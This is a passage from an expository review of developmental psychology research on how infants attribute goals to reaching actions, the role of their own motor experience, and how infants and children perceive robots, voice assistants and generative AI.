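
Infants could have passed the third experiment by remembering how the arm moved instead of where it reached. In the fourth experiment, the actor therefore sat to one side and reached straight ahead during habituation, then moved to the centre for the test. Both test reaches followed a new, diagonal path, but infants still looked longer when he reached to a new place.

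### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how infants who reason in the same way could respond differently at three and six months. Suppose an infant considers two explanations of a man's reaches, that he wants the bear or that he wants to get to the left-hand side. She gives each a probability of 0.5, and she expects 90 per cent of his reaches to fit whichever goal he has.

If he reaches four times for the bear on the left, the four reaches have the same probability under both explanations (0.9⁴, or about 0.656), so her estimate stays at 0.5. After the toys swap places, she has no reason to find either reach more surprising.

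Now suppose the bear is on the left for two of the reaches and in the middle for the other two. All four still fit the bear, but only two fit the left-hand side, which gives the reaches a probability of 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the inverse-planning model, then gives:

P(bear) = (0.5 × 0.6561) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6561 + 0.5 × 0.0081) ≈ 0.99

An older infant who has learned that people usually reach for particular objects might start with a probability of 0.9 that he is after the bear. Four reaches for the bear on the left give her no new evidence, so she stays at 0.9. When the toys swap places, she expects him to reach for the bear 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a reach for the ball surprises her, as it usually does older infants.

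| Four reaches | Probability of an object goal, starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One toy, one place | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One toy, two places | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Two toys, one place | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A hand that simply drops is no more likely to land on the bear if the man wants it, so where the hand lands gives infants no evidence about his goal. This fits the fifth experiment, in which the back of the actor's hand fell on a toy while he looked away.

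On these numbers, the older infant needs four reaches to become as sure that the goal is a place as the younger one is after two. If the explanation is right, three-month-olds should learn that somebody is reaching for a place faster than six-month-olds do. Infants usually get better at such tasks with age, so such a result would be hard to explain otherwise.

### Goals, or whatever stays the same

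The simple rule suggested for rods that vary their approach is that infants store whatever stays constant. This rule also fits the first four experiments. The toy and the place both stayed constant in the first experiment, only the toy did in the second, and only the place did in the third and fourth.

The experiments do rule out an even simpler association between the hand and a toy, because in the third and fourth experiments infants looked longer when the hand was on a toy it had touched before than when it was on a toy it had never touched. The results are also evidence against the idea that infants always notice a change of toy more than a change of place, or the reverse, because which change they looked at longer depended on what had varied earlier.

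Only the falling-hand experiment is evidence against the constant-feature rule. The hand landed on the same toy in two places and the colours changed as before, but infants showed no preference. The difference from the second experiment was statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.034). The actor's hand fell passively and touched the toy with its back while he looked elsewhere. Any of these features might have made infants connect the hand with the toy less firmly, and the researchers did not vary them separately. Woo, Liu and Spelke found that reduced attention to the toys did not explain the result.

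The experiments also differed in setting. The researchers ran the first in the laboratory before the pandemic and the other four over video calls, with a different actor, different toys and longer trials. Infants looked for about twice as long at test in the laboratory as in the first online experiment. Comparing the ambiguous display with the clearer ones therefore means comparing different settings, and the contrast with the object-goal experiment only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The second and third experiments make a better comparison, because both took place online and infants' preferences went in opposite directions.

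The samples also overlap, since 21 infants took part in both of the last two experiments. Some of these infants also contributed to Liu and Almeida's finding that a clear goal matters in the two-object task, so the pooled analysis does not independently support that finding. It is also unknown whether infants need the colours and the bell. In 2021, Woo and colleagues noted that nobody had tried the moving-toy version without them.

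### Other evidence from three-month-olds

Yuyan Luo's group has also studied untrained infants of this age, in Luo's 2011 work with a non-human agent and in a 2018 paper by Choi, Mou and Luo, *How do 3-month-old infants attribute preferences to a human agent?* Woo, Liu and Spelke cite the 2018 paper, with other work, as evidence that three-month-olds take account of what an actor can see, and do not treat her action as goal-directed when she lacks visual access. The constant-feature rule does not easily explain this, because what stays constant in front of the infant is the same whether or not the actor can see it.

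Newer results fit the open-minded account less well. In *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds’ understanding of social versus nonsocial goals*, Yuen and Hamlin (2025) tested whether infants attribute goals more readily when an action has social relevance. In a preliminary analysis of 52 three-month-olds tested with Woodward's procedure, infants showed signs of attributing a place goal only in the social condition. The researchers also recorded the anticipatory eye movements of 36 eleven-month-olds, who showed signs of attributing a place goal only in the nonsocial condition.

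The finding that three-month-olds can attribute place goals agrees with Woo, Liu and Spelke's third and fourth experiments, but the open-minded account doesn't explain why they would do so only in a social setting. The eleven-month-olds resemble the infants in Ganglmayer and colleagues' replications, who tended to look ahead to the old place. Yuen and Hamlin call their findings surprising, and the pattern may change because they had not yet reached their planned sample of 64.

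### Where the later expectation about objects comes from

Supporters of the own-action view can accept most of these results and still ask what teaches infants between three and five months that reaches are usually for objects, if reaching for things themselves doesn't. By five or six months, infants who see an ambiguous reach treat the toy as its goal. In the worked example, this means moving from 0.5 to about 0.9.

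The timing is consistent with the own-action view, and so is the mittens research. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff report Woo, Liu and Spelke's suggestion that mittens lead infants to expect the goal of a reach to be an object, without teaching them about goals in general. On this reading, a few minutes of play strengthen infants' prior expectation that a reach is for an object, and months of real reaching could strengthen it more. The own-action view would then explain how infants learn which goals are likely, but not how they acquire the idea of a goal. That is much less than Meltzoff originally claimed, and closer to Gerson and colleagues' wording that infants' own experience "seems to inform" their sensitivity to other people's goals.

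Some evidence also comes from comparing infants of the same age, who have presumably had similar amounts of time to watch other people. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff describe a 2015 study by Marta Bakker and colleagues, in which one brain response differed depending on whether a grasping hand was turned towards an object or away from it. The difference appeared in six-month-olds but not in four-month-olds. Among five-month-olds, it appeared in those who were better at grasping, though they may have been ahead in other ways too.

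The main alternative is that infants learn by watching. Woo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that infants in industrialised societies see people use the same objects in many places, such as drinking from a cup in the kitchen and in the bedroom, and so learn that what a thing is usually matters more than where it is. Three-month-olds can also learn that where a thing is matters more to one particular person, as they did within 14 reaches at most when researchers showed them a second online display in which two toys alternated in one place.

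If infants learn so fast, though, it is puzzling that three months of watching people hasn't already taught them to expect reaches to be for objects. One possible reason is that many things at home stay where they are, so infants rarely see someone reach for the same object in a new place. Another is that, as Liu and colleagues argue, an ordinary grasp doesn't clearly show a young infant how the hand moves the object. Infants may also learn what one person wants without generalizing to other people. Woo, Liu and Spelke leave open whether infants who see such evidence go on to expect that reaches are generally for objects.

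The infants in Woo, Liu and Spelke's second experiment only watched, and they learned from a display that separated the toy from its place. The watch-only infants in the mittens experiments showed no expectation, which Robson and Kuhlmeier cite as a sign that first-person experience is particularly important. But those infants had watched an adult slide toys around a table for about a minute. They had seen that a hand can move a toy, but not that a person will pursue the same toy wherever it is.

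Acting and watching are hard to separate even in principle, because infants who reach also see themselves reach. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff point out that practice gives infants more chances to see an action, which could improve their expectations even if the motor system contributes nothing. An infant who reaches for a rattle first on her left and then on her right produces the kind of evidence that the ambiguous display lacks. Her reaching might teach her about objects mainly by giving her something informative to watch.

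The origin of the more general idea that people act to make things happen is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say infants might learn it by watching people in their first three months, or might be born with it. Newborns prefer to look at physical events that appear causal, and newly hatched chicks tend to imprint on objects that have taken part in such events. But nobody has shown that a newborn of any species attributes causal powers to an agent.

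On the narrower question about objects, the evidence slightly favours learning by acting over learning by watching, because mittens have changed how infants respond to an ambiguous reach and watching has not yet been shown to. In a fairer comparison, one group of three-month-olds would wear the mittens while another watched several people pursue toys from place to place. Both groups would then see a new person make the ambiguous reach. If the watchers looked longer at the new goal, that would show that infants can learn what reaches are usually for without reaching for things themselves.

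## Whether older infants use their motor system to read goals

Infants could learn what a reach is for by reaching, yet make no use of their motor system (the parts of the brain that plan and control movement) when they later watch somebody else. Research on infants in the second half of their first year bears on three separate claims:

- Experience helps: infants who have performed an action become better at seeing its goal.
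- Motor activity accompanies goal reading: infants' motor system becomes active when they see or expect a goal-directed action.
- Motor activity is necessary: without it, infants can't see the goal.

Direct matching, the theory that infants understand an action by activating their own motor program for it, requires that experience helps infants see goals, that motor activity accompanies seeing a goal, and that this activity is necessary for seeing it. The general-principles view and the association view are compatible with the first two claims but not the third.

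### Practice with canes and cloths

Ten-month-olds rarely use a tool without being shown how, so Jessica Sommerville, Elina Hildebrand and Catharyn Crane could teach them a new action. According to the University of Washington's account, the researchers divided 51 infants into three groups. One group learned to pull in a rubber toy with the crook of a cane. Another watched an adult act out the same learning process, and the third had no preparation.

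All the infants then took a test like the one with the cloths, in which a woman used one of two canes to pull in a toy. After the toys switched places, trained infants looked longer when her usual cane was around the new toy than when the other cane was around the old one. The other two groups looked equally long at both. The effect was strongest in infants who had become best at using the cane.

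The cloth-pulling experiment with 48 eight-month-olds produced a sharper split. After training, 25 of the infants pulled the cloth planfully on at least three of their last four tries. These infants later looked 2.4 seconds longer when the woman's cloth held a new toy than when she took hold of a new cloth. The less successful infants looked 2.7 seconds longer at the new cloth. Infants' skill after training predicted which they would look at longer, but their skill before training did not.

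Gerson and colleagues also had 24 infants watch an adult solve the same problems, each for as long as one of the trained infants had spent on them. These infants saw an average of 24 well-organised pulls, while the trained infants had produced only about six each. The infants who watched still showed no reliable preference for the new toy or the new cloth.

But the trained group as a whole did not differ from the watchers either, because its more and less successful halves cancelled each other out. The evidence that training helped therefore comes from comparing infants who learned well with infants who didn't, and the experimenters could not assign infants to learn well. Gerson and colleagues found no differences in age or attentiveness between the two halves. But an infant who quickly realises that the cloth brings the toy could use this insight both when pulling a cloth and when watching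 somebody else pull one.

### Training that helps the less skilled

Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, randomly assigned half of 80 nine-month-olds to practise with a cane before a test and the other half to practise afterwards. In the test, an experimenter put the crook of her cane around one of two toys and said "Oooh" without moving it. She then took the cane away and pushed both toys towards the infant. Infants who had already practised chose the toy she had hooked 63 per cent of the time, while the others chose it 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

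Parents also answered questions about skills such as pulling a string to get the object attached to it. Among infants who had not yet practised, those who were better at these skills chose the experimenter's toy more often (a correlation of 0.36). Among those who had practised, these skills did not reliably predict choices, and practice made a clear difference only to infants with weaker skills. Three or four minutes of training seem to have taught these infants something the others had already learned at home. Parents' ratings of other motor skills did not predict infants' choices, so general motor maturity probably doesn't explain the link.

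Unlike the earlier studies, this one found no sign that infants who got better at using the cane benefited more from the training. Chung and colleagues suggest this may be because the experimenter gave infants the toy after every attempt, even a failed one. Infants could then have learned that people use canes to get toys without learning to do it themselves. If so, the training helped by teaching them what canes are for rather than by giving them a motor program.

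The trained infants had also repeatedly received toys from the crook of a cane, so they may simply have liked a toy better after seeing it in one. The experiment had no group that only watched, so it can't show that infants had to use the cane themselves.

Recent practice also seemed to matter in an experiment by Erin Cannon and colleagues (2012), which Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff describe. Some 12-month-olds put toys into a container before watching an adult do it. Those who had done this more successfully looked ahead to the container earlier. Infants who watched first showed no such link, although they should have been about as skilled at the task. Practice may have brought the action to mind, so infants recognised it sooner.

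Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that experience with an action helps older infants see its goal. But the tool studies come from a small group of collaborators, and even a large training effect would not show what infants' motor systems do while they watch.

### What the brain recordings measure

Researchers measure motor activity directly by recording electrical signals from infants' scalps. They usually look at the mu rhythm, which *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* places at about 6 to 9 cycles a second in infants. This rhythm weakens when infants move and when they watch somebody else move, so researchers usually take a weaker rhythm as a sign that the motor system is active.

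Marta Bakker and colleagues measured a different brain signal, the P400, as four-month-olds who had received sticky-mittens training watched a reaching hand. The P400 is also sensitive to where people look and point, so it can't show whether the infants' motor systems were active. The study is evidence that experience changes how infants process a reach, but not that they process it by simulating the movement.

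In their earlier study of this signal, six-month-olds responded differently to hands turned towards and away from an object, but not when the hand was shaped for a grip between thumb and finger. The researchers thought this was because infants of that age have less experience with the finer grip, but they didn't measure how well these infants could perform it.

Studies of the mu rhythm give more direct evidence that experience affects motor activity. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff describe a study in which ten-month-olds performed one new action and watched another, each with its own sound. Afterwards, only the sound of the action they had performed produced more motor activity than an unfamiliar sound. But in another study, nine-month-olds showed motor activity when they heard the sound of a toy they had only seen someone else shake. They had presumably shaken other toys and may have drawn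 on that experience.

Here too, more than the experience of moving may matter. Researchers had infants of seven to nine months, who could not yet walk, step on a treadmill while watching either live video of their own legs or a video of another infant's. Their motor systems later responded more strongly to videos of infants walking. The response was no stronger in infants who had taken more steps, but among those who saw their own legs, it was stronger in those who had paid more attention to the video. These infants may have been learning how their own movements looked.

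### Motor activity without a matching movement

Direct matching predicts that infants' motor system responds only to movements they can make. Southgate and Begus (2013), in *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants*, tested this with 33 nine-month-olds. One group saw a hand repeatedly take one of two objects, another saw a mechanical claw take it, and a third saw the object move by itself. The other object always stayed still.

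The infants then saw still pictures of each object alone. The researchers measured the mu rhythm during the first half-second, before anything moved, and left out trials in which infants moved their own limbs. The rhythm weakened when infants saw the object that usually moved (p = 0.001) but not when they saw the other one (p = 0.44). The researchers found no sign that it mattered whether infants expected a hand or a claw to move the object, or the object to move by itself (p = 0.95).

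Nothing in an infant's own repertoire matches an object sliding across a screen with nobody touching it, though a defender of direct matching could say that a claw is enough like a hand for infants to match the two. Southgate and Begus conclude that motor activity is a result of identifying a goal, not the cause. This fits Southgate's proposal that infants use the motor system only after they have identified a goal. She and Begus suggest that infants who have no matching motor program may use another that could bring about a similar result. As support, they cite evidence that adults born without hands use brain areas for moving their feet when they watch hand actions.

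The experiment is good evidence that motor activity doesn't require a matching movement, though with about 11 infants in each group it could have missed a moderate difference between hand, claw and object. It is weaker evidence that the infants had identified a goal. They only needed to remember which object moved, and the self-moving object had no visible goal. They might also have been getting ready to reach for something that was about to move, and leaving out trials with limb movements would not rule that out.

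Other recordings link infants' motor activity to prediction. In an earlier study, Southgate et al. showed nine-month-olds part of an action and found motor activity only when the infants could infer a likely outcome. *Visual statistical learning leads to predictive motor activation in the infant brain* reports that motor activity increased before actions infants could predict from a learned sequence, but not before random ones. An infant can learn such a sequence without knowing what the actions are for, so these signals are consistent with the association view.

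Motor activity seems to accompany goal reading, but it also accompanies the expectation of events that may have no goal. A weaker mu rhythm shows that an infant's motor system is probably active and, if the recording starts early enough, that it became active before the movement. It can't show whether the activity helped the infant identify a goal, make a later prediction, or neither.

### Steps that infants can't take

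de Klerk, Southgate and Csibra (2016), in *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants*, asked whether infants can predict a human movement they have never performed. They showed 24 eight-month-olds, none of whom could walk, videos of other infants' legs stepping on a treadmill. The legs disappeared behind a screen for 0.4 seconds, then reappeared either at the right point in the step or too early or late in it.

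The infants looked longer after a mistimed step (p = 0.022), so they apparently kept track of the movement while it was hidden. They showed no such difference when the videos were upside down (p = 0.836), although the effect did not differ reliably between upright and upside-down videos. De Klerk and colleagues think the infants had learned the timing of steps by watching people walk.

In a second experiment, de Klerk and colleagues recorded the mu rhythm of 16 other infants. The leg area of the motor system was more active while upright steps were hidden than while inverted steps were hidden. One would expect this if infants were using a motor program for a similar movement, such as kicking. But activity during the upright steps did not differ reliably from the resting level before or after them, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

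The first experiment counts against the idea that infants must be able to perform a movement to predict its course. But it concerns the timing of a step, not its goal, since the legs weren't going anywhere. Infants who can't walk can still kick in a rhythm much like walking, so the experiment does not show that infants can follow a movement without help from their motor system.

### Taping infants' hands

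A better test of whether infants need motor activity to read goals is to interfere with it while they watch. Adults whose hands are tied look at the target of somebody else's grasp later than usual. Tapping their fingers also makes adults worse at looking ahead to the target, but doing a memory task does not. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff adapted the hand-tying method for 12-month-olds.

Each of the 48 infants watched up to eight reaches while their hands were free and up to eight while both hands were restricted. An experimenter taped each thumb alongside the first two fingers and covered the hand with a thumbless mitten, so the infant could not grip anything between thumb and fingers. The infants had no other task to do with their hands. Half began with their hands free and half with them taped.

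The infants faced a Y-shaped chute with a large object (4 cm across) at the end of one arm and a small one (1 cm) at the end of the other. A woman slowly moved her hand down the stem of the Y, with her fingers either spread wide, as if to take the large object, or held in a narrow grip that suited the small one. The researchers measured how much longer infants looked at the object that matched her grip than at the other before her hand turned. They expressed this difference as a percentage of the time infants spent watching the scene.

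On average, taping infants' hands made no significant difference to their preference for the matching object (p = 0.622). The preference was −1.7 per cent with free hands and −0.8 per cent with taped hands, so infants looked slightly less at the matching object in both conditions, but the overall preference was not reliably different from zero.

However, the effect of taping depended on infants' parent-reported fine motor skills (p = 0.017), and more strongly when the woman used the narrow grip (p = 0.032). The table shows, in percentage points, how much stronger the predicted preference for the matching object is in an infant whose skills are one standard deviation above average than in an average infant. These figures are calculated from the published estimates.

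| Woman's grip | Infant's hands free | Infant's hands taped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4.4 | −3.2 |
| Wide | 1.9 | 1.4 |

When the woman's grip suited the small object, more skilled infants tended to look at it more if their hands were free and less if their hands were taped. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff suggest that skilled infants draw on their own motor representation of the grip, and that the tape interferes with this. Less skilled infants may not have relied on such a representation.

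This is the most direct evidence so far that motor activity affects how infants process an action, but it comes from one study, and the results did not quite match the researchers' prediction that taping would reduce infants' preference overall. The tape should also have made a wide grip harder to form, yet it made almost no difference on wide-grip trials. Perhaps 12-month-olds are so familiar with a wide grip that they don't need to simulate it, but the researchers did not test this.

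Skilled infants might instead have lost interest in the small object because they could no longer pick it up. That can't be the whole explanation, because they should then have looked more at the large object on wide-grip trials too, and they didn't. Tape may also bother infants more if they are used to using their fingers. Infants watched the scene for about the same time with and without tape, but this comparison covered the whole group and might have missed a difference between more and less skilled infants. Tape that leaves the grip free would be a better control, as Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff acknowledge.

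### Is motor activity necessary?

The taping experiment can't show that infants need their motor system to read goals. Even with their hands free, infants as a group did not look more at the matching object, so the group showed no ability that taping could have removed. Restraining adults' hands makes them slower or less accurate at predicting a grasp but does not stop them from understanding it.

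The evidence is much stronger that infants don't need a motor program matching the action they see. Five-month-olds attributed a goal to a self-propelled box, and three-month-olds distinguished efficient from wasteful reaches before they could reach properly themselves. Infants may still use a matching program when they have one, and it may make their predictions faster or more precise.

It is harder to rule out that infants need motor activity of some kind. Southgate and Begus's results are compatible with this possibility, because the motor system was active even when infants expected an object to move by itself. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff suggest combining hand restraint with habituation experiments and brain recordings. If the recordings showed that restraint had suppressed infants' motor activity, but the infants still looked longer when a hand took a new toy, that would be good evidence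 that they can identify the goal of a reach without motor activity.

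## How infants and young children treat robots and voice assistants

The claws, boxes and animated shapes in infant experiments are mostly laboratory props, but many children now meet robots and voice assistants at home. Each of these machines has some human features and lacks others. A humanoid robot has a head, eyes and hands but is made of metal. A robot vacuum cleaner starts moving by itself and turns away from chair legs, but it has no face and doesn't hold conversations. A smart speaker answers people who talk to it, but it has no hands and never moves. Children's responses to them can therefore help show whether a machine's resemblance to a person or its behaviour matters more to children.

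Researchers have used four kinds of evidence: where infants look, whether they follow a robot's gaze, whether they copy a robot, and what older children say when asked. These measures may depend on different abilities, and they suit different ages, since only older children can answer questions.

### What children say about generative AI

The newest evidence comes from asking children about AI that writes and makes pictures. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 45 per cent of six- to nine-year-olds talked to a smart speaker every day, and about half of parents of three- to 12-year-olds said their child had used generative AI.

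Langer and colleagues told 37 children aged six to ten about a teacher called Ms Shelby and an AI called SmartBot. The children watched an experimenter type a request for a story about outer space, and SmartBot produced one. Then, in a game, they guessed whether Ms Shelby or SmartBot had made various texts and pictures. Afterwards, they answered the same yes-or-no questions about both. Four of the questions were about agency: whether each chooses to do things, makes decisions, thinks for itself or herself, and always gives correct information.

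Children's ratings varied, but on average they rated SmartBot's agency much like the teacher's. 95 per cent understood that SmartBot is not alive. Children of this age can apparently understand that a machine is not alive and still think that it chooses and decides.

The similar ratings may exaggerate how alike SmartBot and the teacher seemed to the children. One of the four items, always giving correct information, reflects reliability rather than choice, and a child might credit a computer with it but not a teacher. A child who thought the teacher chooses, decides and thinks for herself but sometimes makes mistakes would give her three out of four. The same child would also give SmartBot three if they thought it decides, thinks for itself and is always right but doesn't choose. The experimenters had also introduced SmartBot as something that can write, invent and create, which are words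 people normally use for one another.

In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi studied how a robot's mental capacities affect children's opinion of it and their trust in what it tells them. Their work helps show why it matters whether children think a machine has a mind, but not what leads them to think so.

### A speaker that talks and a vacuum cleaner that moves

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) make the clearest comparison of speech with movement in *The minds of machines*. They asked 127 children aged four to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and a humanoid robot. Neither household device has a face or a human body. In an account from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, Kushnir explains that Alexa talks and communicates, whereas Roomba moves and reacts to its surroundings.

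The children watched short videos of the devices before answering. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences reports that they attributed some features of agents to all three machines but judged Alexa smarter than Roomba. So children can credit a machine with some sort of mind even if it has no hands or face and doesn't move. Whether it can answer people seems to matter more to them than whether it can get around a room.

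In infant experiments, by contrast, movement has mattered a great deal. The faceless oval that beeped in conversation had to move by itself and rotate before infants encoded its goal. But being smart is different from having a goal. Alexa answers questions about the world, which gives children a reason to call it smart. Roomba shows little knowledge, but children can see it cleaning the floor and changing direction when something is in the way. A child could think, without contradiction, that Alexa knows more and that Roomba is trying harder to get something done. The two devices also do different jobs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speech.

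*Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) examines whether children's ideas about free will apply to robots. Choosing requires being able to do something else, whereas someone can have a goal with only one way to pursue it. In the 2023 study, children's views on whether the machines could have acted otherwise in moral situations changed with age. Flanagan and colleagues take this as a sign that children gradually learn about the limits of technology.

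### Age and familiarity

In that study, older children also attributed fewer features of agents to the machines than younger children did. Langer and colleagues found no link between age and ratings of SmartBot's agency, although they cite earlier research in which younger children were more likely to overestimate a machine's agency.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Langer and colleagues tested no four- or five-year-olds, and their sample of 37 had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.45 or larger. The larger study is a better guide because it covered a wider range of ages, so children probably become more sceptical with age. A chatbot might also slow this change by doing things that older children associate with thinking, but a sample of 37 is too small to show whether it does.

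Children may become more sceptical because they learn how machines work, or because they grow stricter about what counts as choosing. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, describes an experiment by van Straten and colleagues on the first possibility. They suspected that eight- and nine-year-olds see a robot as humanlike because they don't fully realise that it is programmed. The results from 144 children were ambiguous, and the researchers wondered whether children understand that a robot is more like a technology than a person even after being told so repeatedly.

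The review suggests that researchers may be responsible for part of the misunderstanding. Adults who grew up when only people talked may assume that a child who says Alexa "thinks" is treating it as human. But a child who has always been used to talking speakers may use the word for both people and machines without confusing them. Researchers could check this by asking children what follows from Alexa "thinking", such as whether it would still look for a song if nobody had asked for one.

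The effect of familiarity is even less clear. In 2008, when only two of the children they tested had a Roomba at home, Bernstein and Crowley linked children's ideas about robots to their experience with them. *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations* examines the same question in children born a decade later, who grew up around voice assistants. But a link with exposure wouldn't show that using a device had changed children's ideas, because families who buy these devices may also talk about technology differently.

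Langer and colleagues found that children who used more technology at home were worse at telling AI-generated material from human work. But the measure of use also counted television, tablets and video games, so the result doesn't show that familiarity with AI misleads children. Also, a child who can't tell whether a person or an AI made a picture doesn't necessarily think that AI makes choices.

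Teaching children about robots would be a more direct test. *A child-robot theater afterschool program* reports that children's ideas of robots' mental capacities changed after they worked with robots on a performance. But the researchers interviewed only nine children about their opinions, and the children had both learned about robots and spent time with them, so either could explain the changes.

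### A robot that goes round an obstacle

Infants can't answer questions about choice, but researchers can test whether they see a robot's movement as having a goal. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of children aged two to 35 months. Twenty-four used humanoid robots, and few included a comparison group that saw a person or another kind of object. The review includes only robots with eyes, so it covers the machines that look most like people and leaves out speakers and ordinary robot vacuum cleaners.

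The youngest infants to attribute a goal to a robot were six and a half months old. In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues tested them on the barrier task with a person, a humanoid robot and a moving box. According to Biro and colleagues, the infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. They expected both the person and the robot to take an efficient route to their destination.

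The robot's resemblance to a person seems to explain the difference, since the box could also move by itself. Infants probably didn't mistake the robot for a person. Flatebø and colleagues describe another experiment in which infants aged 6 to 14 months responded to a very lifelike android much as they did to a human, but distinguished a mechanical-looking robot from a human. A head, a body and arms may be enough for infants to see something as an agent, even when it is clearly not a person.

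Infants can see an object's actions as goal-directed even if it doesn't look human. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, infants attributed a goal to a box that varied its route. A human appearance may make infants readier to see a goal when a machine's behaviour gives little evidence of one.

Strict direct matching can't easily explain this result, because infants of this age can't walk round an obstacle themselves, and the robot moved on wheels. Meltzoff's "like me" account fits better, because infants could compare the robot's head and arms with their own, but it doesn't explain why infants saw the box as goal-directed once it varied its route.

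### Predicting a robot's reach

By 17 months, infants also look ahead to the target of a robot's reach. In *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022) showed 30 infants videos of a woman or a humanoid robot reaching for one of two toys. An eye tracker recorded the infants' gaze, which reached the toy an average of 0.73 seconds before the hand did, whether the hand was human or robotic.

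Manzi and colleagues contrast this with experiments on mechanical arms, which infants often fail to anticipate before 18 months unless the arm shows signs of agency. They suggest a humanoid robot is easier to anticipate because it looks more familiar. But they didn't show infants a mechanical arm, and the earlier experiments used different displays.

The equal averages are also weaker evidence than they look. The main comparisons included only 14 infants who saw the woman and 12 who saw the robot, so they could have missed a difference of half a second. The robot also turned its head towards the toy as it moved its hand. Infants could have followed its head, or looked at an interesting toy before the hand got there, without working out the robot's goal. Unlike the two-object reaching task, the experiment didn't test whether infants connected the reach with the toy or with the toy's location.

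### Would anyone talk to a robot?

The robot's behaviour mattered more when researchers asked whether infants see a robot as something to talk to. In a 2005 experiment, ten-month-olds watched a humanoid robot either interact with a person, move like a human without interacting with her, or stay still. A second person then came in and talked either to the robot or to the first person.

Infants who had seen the robot stay still, or move without interacting, looked longer when the newcomer talked to it than when she talked to the person, apparently because they found it odd to talk to a robot that didn't interact. Those who had seen it interact looked about equally long at both scenes. The robot looked the same throughout, so its appearance can't explain the difference. Humanlike movement wasn't enough either, since infants who had seen the robot move without interacting responded like those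 who had seen it stay still.

The finding depends on one group showing no preference, which could also happen if the interaction had made the robot less novel. Infants might also learn that people talk to an object, as they talk to telephones, without thinking that the object has a goal of its own.

In another experiment that Flatebø and colleagues describe, nine- and 12-month-olds became more upset when a robot moved on its own. They may have taken it for an inanimate object and not expected it to move, although a strange machine that suddenly starts moving could be frightening anyway.

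### Following a robot's gaze

When a robot turns its head towards something, an infant who looks there too may be treating the robot as able to see. Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) tested this in *“Social” robots are psychological agents for infants*, with 64 infants aged 18 months and a metallic humanoid robot half a metre tall. The infants first watched the robot and an adult together for under two minutes on average. One group saw the two respond to each other. For example, the adult asked where the robot's tummy was and the robot touched its torso, or she raised her arm and it copied her. An operator in the next room controlled the timing.

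A second group saw the robot make the same movements while the adult sat still. For a third group, the adult performed her actions in reverse order, so that they didn't seem to match the robot's. For the fourth, the adult talked and gestured but the robot didn't respond. The adult then left, and the robot turned its head towards one of two objects on each of four trials.

An infant scored +1 for looking first at the object the robot faced, −1 for looking first at the other, and 0 for looking at neither.

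| What infants saw first | Followed the robot's gaze at least once | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult respond to each other | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moves, adult sits still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Robot and adult out of step | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Adult acts, robot stays still | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

Only the first group's average score was reliably above zero. Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that infants used the interaction as evidence that the robot could see. They suggest that infants start with some belief about how likely a robot is to be an agent, then revise it as they watch. If a robot ignored somebody who was talking to it, that would count as evidence that it is not an agent.

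The robot looked the same in all four groups, so looking human wasn't enough to make infants follow its gaze. The evidence that infants needed to see a real exchange is weaker. An exact test on the published counts gives p = 0.07 when comparing the first group with the second, and p = 0.25 when comparing it with the third. The first group differed clearly only from the group whose robot never responded (p = 0.001), and that robot also made no arm movements to catch infants' attention before the test.

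The count of infants who followed the robot's gaze at least once is also a lenient measure. An infant who looked at a random object on every trial would have about a 94 per cent chance of being counted. The average scores allow for wrong guesses, and they differ little between the first two groups. Infants may follow a robot's gaze more when the robot is active, and conversation may add an effect too small to detect with 16 infants per group.

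Meltzoff and colleagues speculate that the robot's imitation of the adult was especially important. This would fit the "like me" account, but the robot also answered questions and took turns. The researchers also didn't test a machine without a head or eyes. Johnson and colleagues had found that infants turned in the same direction as a faceless oval that beeped in conversation, although Johnson's team counted any look to the correct side, even if it didn't reach an object.

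### Learning from a robot's gaze

Yuko Okumura and colleagues found in 2013 that 12-month-olds followed both a person's gaze and a robot's, but only the person's gaze helped them learn about the object. Flatebø and colleagues describe related experiments in which infants of this age did more than react to the movement of the robot's head. Still, the infants didn't expect an object to appear where the robot was looking, although they did expect one where a person was looking.

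Here the robot's humanlike head and eyes were not enough, even when it turned towards the object. Okumura suggests that infants expect more from a human gaze because they know people better. Infants responded more to the robot's gaze when it also spoke, so its behaviour could make up some of the difference. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, Flatebø and colleagues compare a person and a robot at a later age and report that infants still followed the person's gaze more often.

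These findings limit what we can conclude when infants attribute goals to a robot. An infant may expect a robot to go around an obstacle without expecting it to know where interesting things are or to be a useful teacher. Flatebø and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 13-month-olds did not expect a robot and a person to cooperate, even when the display included social cues.

### Copying what a robot tried to do

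Children's copying can show more about whether they see a robot's actions as goal-directed if the robot fails to complete an action. In a procedure that Meltzoff introduced in 1995, a child watches an adult try and fail to do something, then gets the same objects. A child who completes the action can't just be repeating what she saw. Eighteen-month-olds completed the action after watching a person fail, but not after watching a mechanical device.

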